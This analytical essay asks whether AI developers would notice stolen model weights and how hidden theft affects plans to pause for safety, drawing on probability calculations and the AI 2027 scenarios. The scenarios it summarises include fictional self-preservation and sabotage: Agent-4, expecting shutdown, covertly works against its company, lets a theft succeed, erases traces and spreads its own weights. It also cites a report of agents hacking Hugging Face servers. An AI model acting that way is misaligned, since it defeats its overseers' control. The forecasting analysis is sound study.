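The brothers interviewed more than 100 specialists, but they name few of them and have blacked out parts of the public version, so outsiders cannot check most of their claims. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes OpenAI's reply that the claims "appear outdated". Perrigo also relays a case the brothers heard about, in which attackers stole intellectual property from a top company's AI data centre, but does not say whether they took weights. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an outside expert, agreed that American AI companies' defences are no match for Chinese attackers.

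Being penetrated is less serious than losing the weights. A spy who reads internal documents or a hacker inside the email system has penetrated a company, but doesn't necessarily have the model. The claim about regular thefts does concern weights. If the insiders had evidence for it, the thefts were noticed, and several companies must have kept them secret. The insiders may instead have been guessing from the poor state of security, in which case their claim is an opinion about how easy theft would be. One researcher told the brothers that staff jokingly called their employer the leading Chinese AI lab because "probably" everything it did was being spied on, which suggests guesswork.

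The claims are still some evidence, because people who worked inside these companies believed that a state could take the weights without much trouble. The Indian Express reports similar warnings from five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. Some employees had argued that foreign governments could get sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders and states. Even if someone did steal a model in 2023, it would be of little use to a rival in late 2026.

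### How much silence should reassure

A company that has found no sign of a theft has some reason to feel safer, and the size of that reason depends on how good it is at finding thefts. Let *p* be the chance that a theft happened, judged before looking for signs of one, and let *d* be the chance that the company would have detected it. The company can have found nothing for two reasons. Either there was no theft, which has probability 1 − *p*, or there was one and the company missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). Together these come to 1 − *pd*. The chance of a theft, given that the company detected none, is therefore

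*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.5. Out of 100 companies, 30 have had a model stolen, and 15 of those have noticed. Of the 85 companies that haven't noticed a theft, 15 have lost a model, or about 18%. If *d* is 0.2, 6 companies notice. Of the other 94, 24 have lost a model, or about 26%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Chance of a theft before looking for signs | Company would detect 20% of thefts | 50% | 90% |
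|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 13% |

In the left-hand column, finding no sign of theft hardly changes the estimate. A company with poor detection would usually find nothing even if its model had been stolen, so someone who starts out thinking a theft is likely should still think so after years without an alarm. In the right-hand column, finding nothing makes the estimate much lower.

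People can easily overrate the absence of a public copy as evidence that a model hasn't been stolen. According to Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say* (2024), Edouard Harris told of a security official at an AI lab who dismissed worries about Chinese theft because no similar model had appeared in China. The story reached Harris through at least one other person, so the details may be wrong. But the reasoning is common, and it works only if a thief would probably release the stolen model. If nine thieves in ten would keep it private, the absence of a public copy is a test with a *d* of 0.1, and it would lower a 30% estimate of the probability of theft to 28%.

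The only published figure for *d* is 46.9%, from Dean's second poll. That would justify a *d* of about 0.5, but the poll had ten respondents and concerned what the US government would learn in 2027, when Dean expected it to be far more involved with AI companies than it had been. Past thefts have had longer to surface than the month in the poll question, which suggests a higher value. But a thief who stays hidden for the first month is probably one of the more careful ones, and RAND has observed that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, which suggests a lower value. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 seems reasonable for the past few years.

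*d* is lower for the public than for the company, because a company may detect a theft and say nothing. Harris and Harris link to a news report about a hack that exposed internal secrets at OpenAI and that the company had not disclosed a year later. Suppose a company would notice half of all thefts and disclose two in five of those, so that the public hears of a fifth of all thefts. With a *p* of 0.3, the company should put the chance of a theft at 18% if it has noticed nothing, while an outsider who has heard nothing should put it at 26%. About 10 of the outsider's 26 percentage points come from the possibility of a theft that the victim noticed and kept secret. Such a theft doesn't upset the victim's own plan for its lead, but it can mislead a government or a competitor that plans around the same lead.

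### More companies and more time

Even a small yearly risk adds up over several developers. If each of five leading American companies has a 5% chance each year of having a model stolen without noticing, the chance that this happens to at least one of them over three years is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. With a yearly risk of 1%, it is 14%. The risk for each company probably grows as releases speed up and models become more valuable, because every new model gives spies another reason to try.

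This calculation treats the companies' risks as independent, but they aren't, because the companies share some suppliers and software, and a single flaw could expose several of them at once. If thefts cluster in this way, then for the same yearly risk at each company, it is less likely that any theft has happened, but more likely that a thief who has one company's model also has another's.

The total is little help in judging a particular pause, because most of it comes from older models. The leader mainly needs to know whether a rival has taken its newest model. At a yearly risk of 5%, the chance that a given company has had its newest model stolen in the past six months is about 2.5%. So a company could believe both that somebody has probably stolen a frontier model at some point and that its own latest model is probably safe. The second belief assumes that each theft is a new break-in.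 If a spy who joined the company two years ago and stole earlier models is still there, they have probably taken the newest one too.

Dean's first poll also allows a rough estimate of *p*. If "most likely" meant a 50% chance of theft by a state between November 2024 and the end of 2029, and the risk was the same every month, the chance of theft by November 2026 would be about 24%. If participants meant 80%, it would be about 47%. Given that no theft has come to light, the first figure falls to between 13% and 20% and the second to between 30% and 41%, with the lower end of each range for *d* = 0.5 and the higher end for *d* = 0.2.

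The lower half of this range is more plausible. The participants probably expected most of the risk to come later, as models became more valuable to states, so the first two years would carry less than an even share. The range also covers theft by any state from any American company, so the chance that the leader's closest rival has the leader's current model must be smaller. But even 5% or 10% is a high risk for a plan whose failure could leave a rival with a dangerous model while the leader has paused.

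### Evidence that could change the estimate

Discovering an old intrusion would raise a company's estimate of the chance that its model had already been stolen, for two reasons. The company would learn that somebody had been inside for months with time to take the weights. It would also learn that its detection was worse than it had thought, which would make the lack of earlier alarms weaker evidence that nothing was stolen. OpenAI had a lesson about its detection in 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that researchers found warning signs from two months before the attack, and that OpenAI has acknowledged it should have reacted faster to some of the early signs. The same outlet's *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which gave OpenAI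 far more to notice than a quiet theft would.

Friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use for much of their work, through flaws in other companies' software, according to *AI #192*, an October issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. Slack doesn't hold the weights, but an intruder who reads the staff's messages can learn who has access to the weights and how the defences work. The break-in did no great damage, and careful companies hire people to attempt such attacks. Still, its success makes it a little more likely that a hostile hacker had already used a similar route.

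Companies also respond to such findings. The Indian Express, citing one person familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. If that improves detection, a future year without a reported theft will be stronger evidence that none happened than such years were in the past.

Even one doubtful intelligence report could change the estimate much more than years without an alarm. For example, an informant in the rival's country might report that engineers there are running a model from the company with an 18% chance of having had one stolen. If such a report is four times as likely when there has been a theft as when there has not, it multiplies the odds of theft by four and raises the chance from 18% to about 46%.

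The company might never receive that tip. Harris and Harris found in 2025 that the leading labs did not get regular threat intelligence from the US government, and that the government knew little about the labs' most advanced models. Officials could therefore have heard that a rival was running an unfamiliar American model without knowing whose it was or how much it mattered. The House Homeland Security Committee found in a November 2026 report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report has a classified annex, and the public cannot know whether it deals with the weights.

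A rival's sudden improvement could be another sign of theft. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the surprise in June when Z.AI's GLM-5.2 seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks. Theft could have produced such a jump, but distillation is a more ordinary explanation. According to Help Net Security, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. The jump was also smaller than it first appeared, since AISI's tests of hacking skill placed GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. A rival's progress is evidence of theft only to the extent that distillation, published research and its own work can't explain it, and nobody can measure their contributions well enough to know how much remains unexplained.

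The overall gap has not suddenly narrowed either. 80,000 Hours notes that almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough, China's best models are still about six months behind. This is evidence against a rival having stolen a leading model and put it on sale, but very weak evidence against theft by a careful rival, which would have good reasons to keep the gap looking normal. If the victim discovered the theft, it would close the way in, its government might tighten chip controls, and a leader that had paused development might resume it. Instead of releasing the stolen model, the thief could release weaker models trained on its output, which would look to outsiders like more products of distillation.

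### The case against a theft

One argument against an unnoticed theft is the size of the file. Dean projected that the weights of a leading model would take up about 8 terabytes by the end of 2026. If a company limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, the slower of the two rates in the earlier example, copying the weights would take about two and a half years, and the model would be obsolete by then. Without such a limit, a thief could copy them in two months, but only by sending about 1.5 megabytes every second without a break, which would give defenders a long time to notice.

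This argument is strong where a company sets strict limits and monitors them. It is weaker elsewhere, because 1.5 megabytes per second is roughly what one high-resolution video stream uses, and a data centre that serves millions of customers sends out vastly more. An insider with access to the right servers might also carry the file out on a drive without using the network, and one such person would be enough. Drawing loosely on the share of spies in the Manhattan Project, Dean assumed that about 20 of some 2,000 employees with access to a leading American company's most sensitive information would be leaking it by the end of 2026.

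A better reason to doubt that a theft has happened is that Chinese companies have an easier option in distillation. CNAS (2026) pointed out in June that distillation gets around the defences on a model's weights. It also generates the training data on American chips, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free, and once one company has improved its model this way, others in China can distil from that model. Companies that can stay six months behind the frontier through distillation have less reason to risk a theft that could bring sanctions or prosecutions.

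The behaviour of Moonshot and Z.AI also suggests that they don't have the weights. If Moonshot had a copy of Claude Fable 5, it could have produced the training data for Kimi K3 in its own data centre. Instead, according to the US agencies, it extracted the data from Anthropic's service. The same reasoning applies to Z.AI and Opus 4.8. A company with the weights might still distil through the service to save its own chips or cover its tracks, but the trouble these companies took to get past blocks is real evidence that they needed outside access to those models in mid-2026.

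That evidence covers only the companies and the models they were querying. It doesn't cover unreleased models, which customers can't distil and which a leader would be most likely to pause over, or a copy that an intelligence service took and shared with nobody. Such a copy would be very hard to detect, but it would do little to shorten the lead unless the rival's researchers used it. Once hundreds of engineers are working with the model on thousands of chips, many more people know about it and could talk. Thefts that threaten the leader's plan most are therefore somewhat easier to discover than those that barely affect it, though the discovery might come only after the rival has started using the model.

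## What published scenarios and wargames assume about theft

There is no known case of a developer pausing while a rival secretly ran a copy of its model. The closest substitutes are scenarios and games in which forecasters work through such a situation step by step. The best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, through a theft of weights, a lead counted in months, and a vote on whether to use that lead to slow down. The scenario is intended as a prediction rather than a recommendation, and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

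In their story, the Americans find out about the theft almost immediately. Much of what happens later depends on that.

### Why China steals Agent-2

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government starts pooling the country's researchers and chips. Its spies already steal methods from American companies all the time, but the weights are harder to get because OpenBrain has raised its security to RAND's SL3.

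Chinese intelligence thinks it could steal the weights with help from its spies, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and improve its defences. The leadership therefore has to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that might be out of reach by then. Agent-1 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%, but the leadership decides to wait.

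In the scenario AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain has a model by January 2027, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. OpenBrain doesn't release the model, but about 200 employees and 50 government officials know what it can do. Several of them are spies, some coerced through relatives in China. In February, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government, and the President adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. Before these improve security, China's leaders order the theft of the model's weights.

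In the story, China expects to be caught, so it delays its theft and steals only once. If it had expected to stay unnoticed, it would have had less reason to wait, and could have taken Agent-1 in 2026 and come back for Agent-2.

### How the Americans find out

The spies use an employee's administrator access to get into the servers and past the encryption. They then send out the model, a file of about three terabytes, in pieces from about 25 servers. The whole operation takes less than two hours. The scenario compares it to a smash-and-grab robbery, which relies on speed more than secrecy.

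In AI 2027, a copy of the AI model Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable.

The scenario doesn't fully explain this discovery. A more technical passage says that the attackers either fool the live monitoring or switch it off. The two accounts could both be true if a second monitor caught what the first one missed, but the scenario doesn't mention one. The size of the file wouldn't necessarily give the theft away either, since three terabytes spread over a day would use only about one part in 3,000 of the data centre's outgoing capacity. The quick discovery is plausible, but the scenario could have left it out without changing any earlier events.

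Their colleague Dean's workshop poll, which put quick discovery at roughly even odds, suggests that it could easily have gone the other way.

### What the copy is worth

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain has about twice as much computing power as DeepCent when the theft happens. DeepCent also has to combine different kinds of chips, many of them older, which makes large training runs slow and prone to failure. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the stolen model, Agent-2, to help with this, because getting mixed hardware to work well mostly takes effort and testing, which Agent-2 can do well. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. If this is right, mixed hardware hinders a thief less than it seems to, because the thief can use the stolen model to make the hardware work better.

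The chip shortage remains. By August 2027, DeepCent has improved its copy of Agent-2 but is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace. It is two months behind, and the gap is more likely to grow than shrink.

These figures are roughly consistent. A rival that started level in February and then moved at half speed would be about three months behind by August. DeepCent does a little better, which may be because its spies also passed on the design of OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3. The theft and the leaks together cut DeepCent's lag from about six months to two.

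If OpenBrain stopped, DeepCent would need about four months to catch up, because it would have to cover two months of OpenBrain's recent progress at half the speed. Nobody in the story distinguishes this lead from the two-month lag. The American leaders hear that DeepCent is two months behind and treat that as all the time they have.

### The security that follows

After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team to prevent another one. OpenBrain cuts most of its data centres' outside connections. It has to keep some fast links between the sites that train its models, so it monitors those more closely and adds another layer of encryption.

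By May 2027, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. OpenBrain still couldn't be sure of withstanding an all-out operation, the kind SL5 is meant to stop, but US intelligence agencies are confident they would at least see China preparing for one. In the story they turn out to be right, although they apparently had no such warning in February.

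Methods leak for longer. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, keeps reporting to Beijing until August, when the US government wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and catches the spy. China then has to train its own models.

The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. They do little damage at first, because China has moved much of its computing power to an isolated site. Nobody on the American side proposes slowing down. Officials see the theft as proof that they are in an arms race.

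### The vote

In September 2027, OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and is secretly working against the company. The safety team finds signs of this and wants to go back to Agent-3. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October, somebody leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. Opponents of a slowdown again point out that DeepCent is two months behind. They argue that slowing down would sacrifice the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or quickly negotiated a treaty.

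The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Both endings use the same two-month figure.

The race ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows the vote to continue. By November, DeepCent has fallen three months behind. China's leader has seen evidence that advanced AI may be misaligned, and he offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees. In 2030, the AI systems kill almost everyone.

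In this ending, a two-month lead is too short to allow a slowdown, and a three-month lead is a reason to keep going. This is a problem for Anthropic's argument in *2028* that a longer lead gives a country room to be careful. A longer lead may give the country that room, but its leaders still have to want to use it, and being further ahead can also make them more confident of winning.

### How the slowdown ending spends the lead

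The slowdown ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives an example of a developer using up its lead to work on safety. The oversight committee first locks the memory shared by copies of the model Agent-4, so that they can't easily coordinate. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them contradicting one another. This gives the company enough proof to shut Agent-4 down.

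OpenBrain then builds a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in plain English so that people can check its thinking. This safety measure means Safer-1 makes AI research only about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. OpenBrain has therefore lost capability as well as time, and by December DeepCent has caught up. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that OpenBrain "burned their lead" over a few months.

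The United States regains the lead with chips. In November, OpenBrain sees the gap narrowing and wants to protect its position. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the five next-largest American developers and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has about 10%. American cyberattacks, and China's precautions against them, also slow DeepCent by about a quarter in December and by 40% in February 2028. By then, OpenBrain's latest model speeds up research by a factor of 200, and DeepCent's by a factor of 150.

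This is consistent with the earlier argument that a leader with more chips can recover after a pause, but the pause gained little time. In April 2028, as OpenBrain's AI systems design a superintelligence, some of the staff beg for more time to check them and are refused because DeepCent is still close behind. DeepCent's model is misaligned, and the American AI eventually makes a deal with it.

The good ending of AI 2027 is weak evidence that a plan that depends on a lead would work. The team wrote the race ending first, based on what they found most plausible, and then looked for a happier ending from the same starting point. They found the second ending harder to write and say they don't recommend many of the choices in it. Kokotajlo later admitted another flaw, that Agent-4 accepts its shutdown without a fight.

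### A game that starts after the theft

The project also runs a tabletop exercise, a role-playing game in which people make decisions for governments, companies and others in a crisis. The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 players, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. The organisers had run it more than 30 times when they wrote the page. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

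The game opens in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that can do the work of its best programmers, and China has stolen the weights and is running its own version. The theft is more serious than in the written scenario, where China has only the previous model at that point. The two sides start with nearly equal models, so any advantage comes mainly from their other resources.

The organisers start the wargame in April 2027 because they consider it the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think it unlikely that any leading AI company will soon be secure enough to stop China from stealing its model weights, and they expect governments to consider extreme measures after that point.

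Most games end with somebody building superintelligence. In some, governments do little and the leading company takes over. In others, the AI turns out to be misaligned. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few. Kokotajlo has also said that sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens quite often. The organisers have not published how many games ended each way or how many groups chose to pause.

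The game is useful for studying how people act once a theft has already removed most of a lead, but less useful for studying hidden theft. The stolen copy is part of the opening situation, so unless the organisers hide it from the American players, they know it exists and that their lead is short.

### A theft that stays hidden

The AI Futures Project has also written about a theft that the victim doesn't detect. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks *AI 2027* to fit the closer race among American companies at the start of 2026. OpenBrain now has two domestic rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind it, while DeepCent is more than six months behind.

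China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, as before. The theft is obvious, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the security teams at all three companies. None of the companies slows down, because each fears losing to the other two.

The second theft happens in October. Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work, expects the company to shut it down. It lets the next Chinese attempt succeed and then removes the traces. OpenBrain notices nothing, and the hackers don't know they had inside help.

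The American government then has Agent-4 tested, concludes that the model is more likely than not to be misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to shut it down, as supporters of a pause would want. Officials also start considering a joint pause with China. Meanwhile, DeepCent is using Agent-4 throughout its research, and by early November the United States has fallen behind China for the first time.

The US government still doesn't know about the theft, but its intelligence agencies notice that DeepCent's AI has improved greatly in less than two months. The President responds by moving most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. The United States narrowly regains the lead in December. By then Agent-4 has spread its own weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries have begun using the model.

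The Americans therefore correct their estimate of the lead without finding the cause. They can because DeepCent uses the stolen model widely and improves very quickly. A thief that improved more slowly, or hid its progress better, would have given them less to notice. Even with these signs, they correct the estimate only after they have shut down their most capable model.

### Whether discovery is the rule

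| Theft | Does the victim notice? | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, in *AI 2027* | Yes, almost at once | Tightens security, attacks DeepCent's computers and keeps developing |
| The programming model, in the tabletop exercise | The organisers place the theft in the opening situation | Varies from game to game |
| Agent-2, in the 2026 scenario | Yes | Tightens security at three companies, which keep developing |
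| Agent-4, in the 2026 scenario | No | Shuts down its own copy, falls behind and pools its computing power |

Thefts are usually discovered in these scenarios. In the exception, the thief has help from an AI that runs the victim's security and wants to escape. Given how long RAND says advanced intrusions usually stay hidden, the scenarios seem to make ordinary spies too easy to catch.

Scenario writers have a practical reason to have the theft discovered. Discovery advances the plot because leaders argue, retaliate and change their security. If nobody notices the theft, the characters have nothing to react to until the consequences arrive. Readers could come away thinking that whoever is ahead will generally know when their lead has shrunk.

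The table also shows that neither theft of Agent-2 makes the leader more cautious about developing AI. The leader protects its next model better and continues at the same speed. No one in these stories considers Greenblatt's suggestion that a leader whose models are leaking should match its rival's pace.

The verified slowdown in *AI 2040* is less relevant to this problem because it doesn't depend on any country staying months ahead of its rival. Stolen weights could still help someone break the deal in secret.

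### AI 2027 with an unnoticed theft

This hypothetical variation on *AI 2027* changes one fact in the published scenario to see what else would have to change. In it, China copies Agent-2 in February 2027, and no monitor raises an alarm. DeepCent uses the copy only for its own research and keeps releasing models that trail OpenBrain's by six months.

In October, the committee has to decide what to do about Agent-4. DeepCent is two months behind, as in the original scenario, but the Americans think it is six months behind. Opponents of a slowdown therefore lose their best argument, because the safety team can propose a four-month pause and still promise a two-month lead. The committee was almost evenly divided when everyone believed the gap was two months, so it would probably be more willing to slow down if it believed the gap was six.

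An unnoticed theft helps in one respect, because it doesn't push leaders to keep using a dangerous model. According to a summary of the lessons from AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the theft makes competition worse by reducing the American lead. But leaders feel that competitive pressure only if they know about the theft, even though the lead shrinks just as much either way.

In the published ending, OpenBrain sees in November that DeepCent is catching up, and the government gives OpenBrain the other companies' chips. In this variation, the committee thinks it has months to spare and has no reason to force five companies out of the race. OpenBrain keeps 20% of the world's computing power, which is twice DeepCent's share instead of five times its share. The United States also knows of no theft to retaliate for, so it may never start the cyberattacks that slowed DeepCent in the original.

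DeepCent would then catch up by December at the latest. The committee would expect to be able to pause for at least two more months, and OpenBrain would spend that time on a model much less capable than Agent-4. DeepCent would overtake OpenBrain with an AI that is probably misaligned, while the Americans still believed they were comfortably ahead.

Negotiations would also be harder. In the race ending, China's leader wants a pause, and he would know that the two countries were nearly level. American officials, believing they were ahead, would take his offer as an attempt to slow them down. He could prove them wrong by showing them his best model, but that might reveal the theft.

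If American intelligence noticed DeepCent's progress in December, as it notices a similar jump in the 2026 scenario, officials would learn of the theft in the middle of a pause, with their best model switched off. In the original, they learned of it in February and had eight months to improve security before the vote. OpenBrain would probably still have Agent-4's weights, and a frightened committee might restart the model even though the company had proof that it was working against them.

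The result is worse if China keeps its access. In the original scenario, the February alarm leads to the new security staff and the closed connections. Without that alarm, China might take Agent-3 in the spring and Agent-4 in September, and the true lead would be close to nothing on the day of the vote. China would also have the model the Americans were trying to stop, whereas Agent-2, which AI Futures Project describes as mostly aligned, would at least have been a fairly safe starting point.

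The committee would also have trouble ruling out a theft, because it would be relying on Agent-4, the model it suspected, to detect intruders on OpenBrain's network. The published story already has this problem, although no character raises it. A real company that wanted to pause because it distrusted a model would need people, or an older model it trusted more, to search its records for a theft. Even that search might miss a theft if the suspect model had been able to change the records.

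This variation depends on several assumptions that could be wrong. DeepCent might not be able to hide so much progress for eight months. The committee might also care less about the lead than its debates suggest, and might vote the same way whatever it believed about DeepCent, since the scenario attributes the vote to slow down to public anger and the members' own fear of misalignment. The loss of the extra chips is more certain, because OpenBrain seeks them when it sees the gap narrowing.

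### What scenarios and games can show

Writing out a scenario month by month can reveal a step that depends on something the planners took for granted. In a plan to slow down and then use extra chips to recover, for example, it shows that the government takes the other companies' chips only after it sees a reason to. A real government could fix this before a pause by deciding to pool computing power at the start, or by agreeing on what evidence about a rival would trigger the pooling.

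Games can also show how people react. A writer controls every character in a scenario, but a congressional aide playing the President in a game may surprise the organisers. Kokotajlo found the treaty in the 2026 scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because players often reach something similar. Players' choices are still imperfect evidence of what leaders would do, because players risk nothing, have only an afternoon, and may know what the organisers believe about AI.

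Neither scenarios nor wargames can show how likely a theft is. China has the weights at the start of every game because the organisers put them there, so 30 games provide no more evidence of theft than one. The two 6–4 votes don't mean that the chance of a slowdown is about half. The more details a story has, the less likely it is that all of them will come true. If a story depends on ten events and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). The details also make the story easier to picture, which can make it feel more likely.

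*AI 2027* presents itself as one of many possible futures and estimates that progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. It also places much more confidence in its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 than in later ones, which include the theft in 2027.

Some of AI 2027's earlier forecasts have held up. It put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, and measurements that year put China's best models about six to eight months behind. Its figure of 12% for China's share of computing power is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 10%. It was less accurate about American companies, because it placed the leader three to nine months ahead of the others, and the real companies were nearly level. These comparisons make the scenario's starting point more credible, but they don't test whether China would steal a model or whether the victim would notice.

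Both scenarios and the game assume that a leader usually notices a theft. Their agreement doesn't test that assumption, because the three are closely related. One organisation produced them all, the second scenario takes its timeline from the first, and the early games helped shape *AI 2027*.

A small change to the game could provide better evidence about hidden theft. The organisers could tell the American players about the stolen weights in half of the games and leave them to find out in the other half, then compare how often and for how long each group paused, and how sure its members were of their lead. They could also record what first made the uninformed players suspect a theft, and whether those players could still change their plans by then.

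## Whether a plan can work without knowing the true lead

A leader may have to decide how long to pause without ever learning whether a rival has its model. In that case, it needs a plan that works reasonably well either way. Several changes to the usual plans could help, and a simple calculation makes the effect of each easier to see.

### A long pause or a short one

The numbers in this example are invented. A leader believes it is six months ahead, but there is a 25% chance that a hidden theft has cut its lead to one month. It can pause for four months or for one. Each month of safety work completed before a rival overtakes it adds 1 to the plan's value, and being overtaken during the pause subtracts *X* from the total.

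Without a theft, the four-month pause is worth 4. With one, the leader gets a single undisturbed month before the rival passes it, which is worth 1 − *X*. On average, the long pause is worth

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (1 − *X*) = 3.25 − 0.25*X*

The one-month pause is worth 1 in both cases, because it ends before even a thief can overtake the leader. The leader should therefore choose it over the long pause only if *X* exceeds 9, meaning that it thinks being overtaken is worse than losing nine months of undisturbed safety work.

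If the chance of theft is *q*, the break-even value of *X* is 3(1 − *q*)/*q*, the three extra months multiplied by the odds against theft.

| Chance of theft | Value of the four-month pause | The long pause is better unless *X* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.85 − 0.05*X* | 57 |
| 10% | 3.7 − 0.1*X* | 27 |
| 25% | 3.25 − 0.25*X* | 9 |
| 50% | 2.5 − 0.5*X* | 3 |

At a 5% or 10% chance of theft, the leader should take the long pause unless being overtaken would be dozens of times worse than losing a month of safety work. Someone who expects the rival to lose control of a superintelligence may well think being overtaken would be that much worse. But the safety work is meant to prevent the same kind of disaster, so that person should also value each month of it more.

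The calculation gives every month of safety work the same value, although the first month might produce the easiest results, or a short pause might produce nothing usable. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his July interview with 80,000 Hours. If he is right, the one-month pause may be worth much less than 1, and even four months may not be enough.

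The calculation also leaves out what happens after the pause. If there was no theft, a leader that pauses for one month still has five months of lead, which it could use for a second pause or a careful handoff. If there was a theft, the same leader is level with a rival that has a dangerous model when the pause ends. The calculation counts no harm from that outcome, so it makes the short pause look safer than it is. *X* should count only the additional harm of being overtaken during the pause.

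Finally, the leader in the example decides once and learns nothing along the way. A real leader could keep looking for signs of theft, and could prepare beforehand so that less depended on the pause.

### Starting the safety work early

A leader can do more of its safety work before it has a model that warrants a pause. If it finishes half of the work by then, the pause may need to be only half as long. A stolen copy also includes any safety training the model received before the theft, although the thief can try to remove it.

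The alignment roadmap by Ryan Greenblatt and his co-author gives some reason to think much of the work could start early. They want the company to check whether its restraints hold against a model trying to evade them, to experiment on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, and to test how models behave on the tasks they would do after a handoff. They expect building these tests to be a substantial part of the difficulty, and possibly most of it. A company could build first versions of the tests with weaker models and adapt them when the dangerous model arrives.

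The drawback of pausing earlier is that weaker models give less help. By Greenblatt's formula, a month of safety research is worth about 1.9 months at the ordinary human pace when AI triples the speed of AI research, and about 5.1 months when AI multiplies it by 15. In the example, the long pause gives an average of 3.25 undisturbed months. At the later stage, those months produce about 16.5 months of research at the human pace, compared with 7.7 from a full four months at the earlier stage. The chance of theft would have to exceed about 83% before the early pause produced more research. A leader therefore shouldn't move its whole pause forward just to get more research done. Starting early does let the leader pause for less time while it has the model most worth stealing.

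The leader can also start safety work early without pausing the development of its models. A company that gives safety a fifth of its people and chips for 20 months puts in as much effort as one that gives all of them for four months. If progress is proportional to resources, both lose about four months of lead. But the first company keeps improving its models the whole time, so a rival with a stolen copy has to catch up with models that are still getting better.

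The main weakness of early work is that its results may not apply to later models. Dario Amodei made this point about the models of 2023. A company might perfect its tests for a kind of deception that doesn't occur in its next model. It also can't check the dangerous model for sabotage until that model exists, so some of the work has to wait for the late pause.

### Pausing in stages

The leader could pause for one month at a time instead of committing to four, and look for signs of a theft before starting each new month. It would search its systems for intruders, ask its government for new intelligence on the rival, and test the rival's latest releases. If the evidence of a theft was strong enough, it would end the pause.

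Suppose the check after the first month would catch a theft half the time. The rival then overtakes a paused leader in only half of the cases with a theft. The pause is worth 3.25 − 0.125*X*, and the break-even value of *X* doubles from 9 to 18.

False alarms reduce this gain. If each of the three monthly checks has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a theft, the average pause when no theft has occurred falls from 4 months to about 3.4. The staged pause is then worth about 2.8 − 0.125*X*, and the break-even value is about 15. The staged pause is still better than committing to four months in advance whenever *X* is greater than about 3.4.

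The first check matters most. In the example, the rival draws level after one month, so a leader that first checked after two months would already be behind. Later checks add less, because a search that misses a skilled intruder in the first month will probably miss the same intruder in the second. A leader that has passed three checks may therefore feel safer than it should.

Pausing in stages also interrupts the research. A team that may have to stop at the end of the month will hesitate to start a three-month experiment. The company can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand which safety projects would continue if the pause ended.

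A leader could also pause briefly at several levels of capability, making some progress between pauses. This works well against a rival that stole a single model. If the two are level and the rival moves at half the leader's speed, a month of work puts the leader ahead by half a month of its own work, and the rival needs a month to catch up. The leader could therefore alternate months of work and months of pause without being overtaken, and its average pace would match the rival's. The method fails if the rival can still steal each new model.

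Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research would be a convenient time to check whether model weights have been stolen, because the company would already have stopped to study the model.

### Promises that state a probability

Anthropic's promise to delay uses a "clear evidence" standard, but a company could instead set a probability threshold in its policy. It might promise to continue a delay while it estimates less than a 25% chance that a competitor has its model, and to take specified actions if its estimate rises above that.

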